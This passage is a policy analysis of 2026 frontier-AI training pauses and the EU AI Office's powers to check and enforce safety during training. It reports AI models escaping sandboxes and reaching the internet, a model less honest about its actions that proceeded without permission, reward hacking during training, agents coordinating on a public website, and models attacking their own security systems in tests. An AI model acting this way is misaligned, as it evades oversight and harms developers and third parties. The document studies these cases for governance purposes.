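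### OpenAI's September pause and the missing release

On 20 September OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October but disclosed this only on 23 October.

To check its repairs, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents succeeded by several routes, escaping their sandboxes, moving between systems and reaching the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed training. It said none of the routes would have let an agent easily reach the internet while hiding from the monitors.

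These results make the pause look justified and cast doubt on the August restart. OpenAI had introduced new network controls that month, but three weeks after the large run resumed, a model got through a gap in them, and deliberate attacks then revealed more gaps. The attacks are still better evidence than a review on paper, because they showed how the controls failed.

Outside confirmation is limited. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November OpenAI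 said that frontier training should run without live internet access, and that it had cut off the entire research cluster.

During the same pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hoped to continue reinforcement learning from the same base model. This was therefore a decision to withhold release, prompted by ordinary internal testing rather than an incident.

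### Anthropic's delay without an incident

The clearest exception to the pattern of pauses following incidents came in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Amodei had called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. The company wanted better protection against theft of the weights and more reliable behaviour from its models. He said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision.

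Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Smaller research projects continue. The large run has not begun, so this is a postponed start rather than a training pause, but it comes closer than any other case to making safety a condition for beginning a new stage.

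*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. Anthropic also decides what counts as satisfactory. The company's share prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned postponing pre-training for "more than a month". The post accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This is evidence that the delay is real, but not that its end depends on safety.

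### Incidents, monitoring and scheduled tests

The table leaves out GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI withheld it from release without pausing its training.

| Start | Company | What it stopped or delayed | What led to the decision | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Mythos Preview run, returned to an earlier checkpoint | Reward hacking seen during training | Three days of training discarded |
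| April | Anthropic | Changes to training environments | Defects that outpaced reviewers | About a month |
| July | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment | Hugging Face breach | Two weeks |
| Summer | OpenAI | Largest reinforcement-learning run | Breach and evidence about Astra's cyber abilities | Until 28 August |
| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Unauthorised access during evaluations | Several weeks, longer for some |
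| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Internet access through a configuration error | 11 days |
| November | Anthropic | Start of pre-training | Higher safety and security standards | At least six weeks, still in force |

Incidents led to most of the halts from July to September. The hold on OpenAI's largest run is a partial exception, because evidence about Astra's capabilities contributed to it. OpenAI hasn't said whether that evidence came from a scheduled test. If it did, the hold would be the closest case to a pause at a milestone. In February, Anthropic acted on what it saw during training, without waiting for a scheduled test or for a model to cause harm outside the company.

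The public record probably understates the role of milestones, because a developer that stops for two days after a bad test has little reason to tell anyone, while a break-in at another company is hard to keep quiet. Anthropic disclosed its February rollback half a year later, in its post about the summer's incidents, which it suspects were partly due to similar defects in training environments. Without those incidents, the rollback might never have become public. Milestone tests that found nothing wrong would be even less likely to become public. These cases also come from only two companies within one year, which is too little evidence to estimate how often scheduled tests change a run.

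A better test might have prevented some of these problems. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built simulations in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. A developer that ran such a test before giving agents difficult hacking exercises would have had a clear warning. But OpenAI designed the test only after learning from the breach what to look for. A model may also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

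OpenAI had already suspended access to another model, built for long tasks, as it reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use, staff had seen failures that the existing evaluations missed. OpenAI restored limited access after writing new tests, improving the model's alignment and adding monitoring of whole sessions.

More frequent testing can also cause incidents, a risk that people debating milestones tend to overlook. The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's incidents happened during cyber evaluations, some of them run with the model's usual safeguards removed. Anthropic then had to suspend the tests it needed to measure how dangerous its unreleased models were. A developer that adds cyber tests to its milestones therefore needs to secure the test environment first, or the extra tests will create more opportunities for the harm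 they are meant to prevent.

### Safety cases and shared thresholds

On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, so that they decide whether to continue before an incident happens. Ideally this would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to training, holding that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, including training and fine-tuning.

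OpenAI's guidelines cover training that discourages misbehaviour, containment of the model, and monitoring. The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI would decide whether a run goes ahead. The team responsible for the run writes the case for it, and someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws, which the first team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time. If a new security flaw undermines the case, the company must activate a plan for pausing all affected runs.

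The vetoes are the most useful part of the proposal because the head of safety can stop a run without winning a vote, and a research chief who wants to finish the model can't approve the run alone. The proposal also reverses the usual burden of proof, since a run without an adequate case would stop even if no test had revealed a danger. Under the EU Code, by contrast, a developer doesn't have to submit its written justification until shortly before release.

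The main weakness of safety cases is that a convincing one can rest on a false assumption. On 19 September, OpenAI's engineers could have argued in good faith that their network kept models off the internet. The dissenting report might have exposed the mistake, but the later attacks by AI agents were a stronger check. OpenAI accepts that safety cases for AI can't yet match those for aircraft or nuclear plants, and calls them an "aspirational north star". By November it said it had introduced safety cases, though the reviewers still worked for OpenAI, whose training run was at stake.

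On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable AI systems may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safeguards improved. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that they had enough protection before building a more powerful system, and the first threshold would concern whether they could reliably monitor a model. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for shared rules.

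This amounts to a milestone that applies to the whole industry. OpenAI suggested measuring it partly by perplexity, which is another way of expressing a language model's loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 1.78 per token gives a perplexity of about 5.9, meaning the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Perplexity has the same drawbacks as loss, in particular that it can't track progress during reinforcement learning. OpenAI wants to use other evaluations alongside it, and would have to rely mostly on those for the agents that caused this year's incidents.

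### The EU Code in the companies' explanations

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, but neither mentions it in the announcements explaining their summer pauses. OpenAI cited its own Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic cited its security and alignment concerns. OpenAI told the American government in August that it planned to delay Astra's release, and a White House official described this as voluntary. The companies may have considered their duties under the Code privately, so the omission doesn't show that the Code had no influence.

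In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document for its legal duties that explains how its practices align with the Code and Californian law. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its internal practices, including those that go beyond the law. The assessments in the Frontier Governance Framework apply to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models in internal use that might circumvent oversight. This suggests that they would usually not cover a model still in training, even though the Code requires risk assessment along the entire lifecycle.

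## What the AI Office can check and enforce during training

The AI Office normally receives a developer's schedule of risk checks before or during a training run, but it doesn't see the results until release unless it asks for them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models and fine companies. No article of the AI Act expressly allows it to stop a training run, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to an unreleased model. By early December the Office had sent several rounds of questions to developers, but it doesn't appear to have announced a fine or a finding that any of them broke the rules.

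### What the Office receives and when

The first document is the notification under Article 52. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it should include an estimate of training compute and the method behind it. Only a company that contests its model's classification should add actual or forecast test scores. The Office therefore learns little more from the developer of the hypothetical 100-day run than that a run of 5×10^26 FLOP is coming.

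The Framework is more informative because it has to describe and justify the trigger points. Under Measure 1.4 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, a signatory must show the Office an unredacted copy of its Framework within five business days of confirming it. If the hypothetical developer notifies the Commission just before day 1 and takes the full four weeks to confirm its Framework, the Office has it by day 35. An established signatory will already have a Framework on file from an earlier model, so the Office receives only updates, each with a changelog explaining what changed and why. A developer that cancelled its day-70 test would have to disclose this within five business days of approving the change, so the Office could learn of the cancellation sooner than it would learn of an alarming test result.

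The developer sends its Model Report, which covers the risks of one model, by the time it places that model on the market. Suppose reinforcement learning ends on day 120 and the developer releases the model on day 150. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report on day 150 and wait another 15 business days, until day 171, for the rest. The interim report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable, but it doesn't have to include detailed test results.

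Reports of serious incidents have their own deadlines. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. These periods start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. If the hypothetical model attacked another company on day 60 and the developer found out on day 63, the first report would be due by day 68.

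| Document | Latest arrival for the hypothetical run | Results from milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Before day 1, or day 16 if the developer failed to foresee crossing the threshold | None, unless the developer contests the classification |
| Framework | Day 35, or day 51 after the late notification | None, but it contains the trigger points |
| Incident report | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement | Only if they help to explain the incident |
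| Model Report | Day 150, or day 171 with an interim report | Those relevant to the systemic risks |

A signatory must also update the Model Report on its most capable released models at least every six months, with some exceptions. An update could arrive while a successor is in training, and it must broadly describe how more advanced models may differ from the current ones. The Office would then learn what the developer expects from the new run, but not its test results.

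### Results from individual milestones

None of the Code's ten commitments requires a developer to send the Office the result of a trigger-point test right away. In the worked example, the developer learned on day 45 that its model had improved sharply at virology. Such a jump, even if confirmed, is neither a serious incident nor a change to the Framework, so the developer could wait 105 days, until day 150, to report it.

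The Model Report must then include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". A confirmed jump in virology capability would surely count, but a test result that the developer dismissed as a false alarm might not. The developer is the first to judge which results are relevant, and the Office could question an omission only if it knew that the test had taken place.

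The AI Office can find out the results of a developer's tests during training by requesting them. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, and to provide it on request. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment. Once the Office has the Framework on day 35, it knows that the developer plans tests on days 40, 55, 70 and 85, and it could request each result a few days after the test. This would take one letter per milestone and no change to the Code. The guidelines also encourage "close informal cooperation" during training, so the Office may already hear some results in conversation, although a developer can choose not to share them until it receives a request.

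### Whether the Act applies before release

A developer might refuse such a request by arguing that the Act doesn't yet cover its model, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models before they come to market. But Article 55 requires companies to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. If the exclusion covered everything before release, the word "development" in Article 55 would have little effect, at least for a first release.

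The Commission's guidelines start a model's lifecycle at the large pre-training run, so the duty to assess and mitigate risks applies from then until the model is retired, but not to small experiments beforehand. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission gave Soares the same answer.

Its officials have also given narrower answers. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the law can be enforced "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. An unnamed official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with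 Hugging Face. The hypothetical developer already has a duty to assess its model on day 40 under the guidelines, but if the unnamed official is right, nobody would enforce that duty until a model had escaped, which is too late for a milestone to be of much use.

One sceptic, Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the AI Act to Soares as product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing. The Act's wording supports him, since it defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, go further and argue that the rules do not cover the research, testing or development phase.

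Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* mentions in its account of the dispute. The exception probably doesn't help the Commission much, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that accidentally breaks into another company hardly fits that definition.

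The two articles could be reconciled by reading Article 2(8) as shielding the work while it is under way, but requiring a developer to be able to show at release how it assessed the risks along the way. Both provisions would then have some effect. A developer that skipped every test during training would be in breach on the day it released the model, but the Office could do nothing about it before then.

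The guidelines also narrow the gap considerably, because they count later work on a pretrained model as part of the same lifecycle. If a company has already released one version, further reinforcement learning from the same base is development of a model that is on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes only work done before a model is placed on the market. Industry analysts have claimed that OpenAI built several generations of flagship models on GPT-4o. On this reading, all the training after the first EU release would fall under the Act, and the exclusion would mainly cover new pre-training runs. A company could argue that a much more capable version is a new model, whatever its base, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

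### The powers in force since August 2026

Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. It may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and require access to the model.

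Article 93 lets the Commission request that a company reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level. Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may reduce a fine for a company that has carried out commitments under the Code.

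The Commission seems to think at least some of these powers apply to models in training. In its guidelines, it warns that companies outside the Code may face extra requests for access "throughout the entire model lifecycle".

### Whether the Commission could order a halt

Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model doesn't help during a training run, because the model isn't on the market yet. That leaves the power to request risk reduction. A pause is an obvious way to reduce the risk from a model that is becoming more dangerous as it trains, and the article doesn't limit requests to a fixed list of measures. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify which measures they could require, and suggested cutting off internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. If the Commission can require that, it isn't clear why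 it couldn't require a pause.

A developer would answer that such a drastic power would have to be explicit. The Act's drafters listed withdrawal and recall, the usual remedies in product law, but did not mention training. Any order would also have to be proportionate, and the Commission would have to explain why tighter security or restricted access was not enough. Article 2(8) also supports the developer's position. The Commission would therefore take a considerable legal risk if it ordered a halt to a first pre-training run. Its case would be stronger for halting reinforcement learning on a model it already regards as on the market.

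The procedure may be too slow in any case. Suppose an employee of the hypothetical developer reports the jump in virology scores to the Office on day 46. The Office sends questions on day 50 and allows two weeks for a reply. It finds the answers insufficient and spends four weeks testing a checkpoint, finishing on day 92. It then has eight days to discuss measures with the developer and make its request before pre-training ends. This timeline assumes that nobody disputes access. The New Indian Express reports that the EU took months to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos model for testing, following American export control orders.

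A negotiated pause is more realistic. If, during talks with the Commission, a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to make that offer binding. The Commission could also warn that it will restrict the finished model in Europe unless the developer deals with the risk first. A company that needs European customers would have to take that warning seriously, although it could still complete the training run and sell the model elsewhere.

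### Requests and incidents up to December 2026

AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office added 38 people for the start of enforcement, launched a confidential tool for whistleblowers and reserved the right to interview company staff. The Office now has about 125 staff. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole.

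The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq gives the 29th. The 24th is more plausible, since Mätzler represents developers before the Office and the 29th was a Saturday. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Another set, on safety, covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Companies whose models have systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55.

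The Commission hasn't named the recipients of the letters, so it is hard to compare its treatment of signatories and non-signatories. Arab 48 reports that they included Chinese companies. The main Chinese developers are not on the list of signatories, so the Office evidently also scrutinizes companies that haven't signed the Code. None of the published topics concerns trigger points or tests during training, but the letters are not public, and the extra questions on Article 55 may cover both.

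The summer's incidents tested the reporting rules. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the first of them before going public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about DseWiki, a German website for software developers. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had used the site as a noticeboard between May and July. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) cites outside researchers who counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents.

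OpenAI filed no formal report on another case from May, in which its systems got into RubyGems, a platform that distributes software packages. The platform suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. OpenAI said the systems had used the platform only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. Soares treats a report as required by the Act. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also describes a failure to report, but adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

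In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing that report, says the Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information. The requests covered the same three topics as the August letters on safety, so the requests and the letters may be the same documents. On 6 November the Office sent the two companies specific questions about the incidents, including how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies do report incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing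 (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

Virkkunen still described opening investigations as a possible next step, so "investigating" was probably too strong a word in October. The Office was still analysing the answers to its first requests. If the hypothetical run had started on 24 August, when the Office sent those requests, it would have finished in early December.

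This may be too harsh on an authority that had held its powers for only four months. Cases normally start with requests for information, and a rushed decision that failed in court would weaken later ones. But *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigned for early enforcement, expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Developers writing their next Frameworks can see that the Office has so far asked about incidents and has not publicly challenged any developer's trigger points.

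### The incentive to write a vague schedule

Testing more often barely slows a run, so the cost of a strict schedule comes from the pauses that test results may trigger. In the worked example, a two-week pause cost up to $144 million in idle chips and delayed $380 million of revenue. If a quarter of that revenue went permanently to a rival, the total loss would be about $240 million.

For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million. A developer that considered only the money would therefore continue training if it put the chance of that fine below 40%. A vague Framework makes the fine much less likely, because the Office would first have to show that the developer should have tested on day 40, that it should have regarded the result as alarming, and that the Act applied at the time.

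A precise schedule also makes it easier to show that a company has broken its commitments. Signatories must periodically review whether they have followed their own Frameworks and record any failures. A company that promises six tests and runs five must record a failure, while one that promises tests "at appropriate stages of development" can run two and report full compliance.

Competition makes this worse. If two rivals both adopt strict schedules, neither loses much ground to the other, but each would do better by relaxing its own while the other stays strict. OpenAI's November call for shared rules rested partly on this argument. A company may still choose strict milestones because its managers fear an accident or its large customers want reassurance. But these reasons are a weak basis for the commitment, which matters most when keeping it would hurt the company's business.

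Unlike any single developer, the Office can compare all the signatories' unredacted Frameworks. If four companies test every two weeks and a fifth tests once at the end, the fifth will find it hard to justify its schedule as state of the art, as the Code requires. Comparison therefore makes it easier to fault a vague Framework, which is hard to do in isolation. The Office would have to make that comparison and be willing to act on it.

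### Common intervals, outside evaluators and standards

The most direct remedy would be a **common interval** between tests. The AI Office could recommend, for instance, a test after every 15% of planned pre-training compute and at least every ten days during reinforcement learning. It wouldn't need to rewrite the Code, since signatories agree to interpret their commitments in line with the Office's guidance. Virkkunen has already mentioned guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this takes. A common interval would also reduce the competitive problem, because the Act covers every company that sells a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

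The main objection to setting a number is that it will soon be wrong. The Code's drafters and the three big developers have all dropped their compute multiples. A fixed interval could also encourage companies to run many shallow tests, which was Anthropic's complaint about its own three-month rule. Making the interval a default would deal with most of this, because a company could depart from it by explaining in its Framework why another schedule catches at least as much. The Office would then have a baseline for judging the explanation, which it lacks today. The chairs wanted the Code reviewed regularly, for example every two years, and the number could be revised then.

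**Outside evaluators** would address a different weakness, which is that the people who run the tests work for the company that wants to finish the model. Virkkunen describes outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act. The Code is less strict. It lets a company explain in its Model Report why it used no independent evaluator, and it doesn't require one at trigger points. A developer could give an outside team access to each scheduled checkpoint and permission to send its findings directly to the Office.

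But there may not be enough qualified teams. According to the Commission's own guidelines, the field is still developing and evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first. Every additional group with access to unreleased weights also makes theft easier, and Virkkunen's list of this year's incidents included some at independent evaluators. Evaluators who depend on a developer for their next contract may be reluctant to recommend a pause that costs it $10 million a day. It would probably be better to start with one or two outside checks late in the run, on the developer's own secure machines, than to require them at every milestone.

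Harmonised standards would carry more legal weight than the Code. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the Act, whereas following the Code is only a way to demonstrate compliance. A standard could set how companies count compute, choose checkpoints and record results, so that the Office could compare the tests different developers run during training. If the standards bodies don't produce a standard, the Commission can adopt common specifications instead.

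Standards take years to write, though, and much of the expertise needed to write them is in the companies they would govern. The result could be a standard that describes current practice and protects it from criticism. The Commission could act sooner by adopting an implementing act that gives the Code general validity throughout the EU, which would extend it to companies that never signed. That would remove the advantage of not signing, but it would also make "appropriate trigger points" the rule for everyone without settling what "appropriate" means.

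Soares reports that Risto Uuk, who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, considers requests for information a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. The Office has hardly used these requests to ask about milestones. It could ask each frontier developer for its last three trigger-point results and the decisions that followed, and publish an anonymous comparison. Companies would object that such results are commercially sensitive and easy to misread, which is a fair reason for the Office to keep the raw scores confidential, but not a good reason for it to go without them until release.
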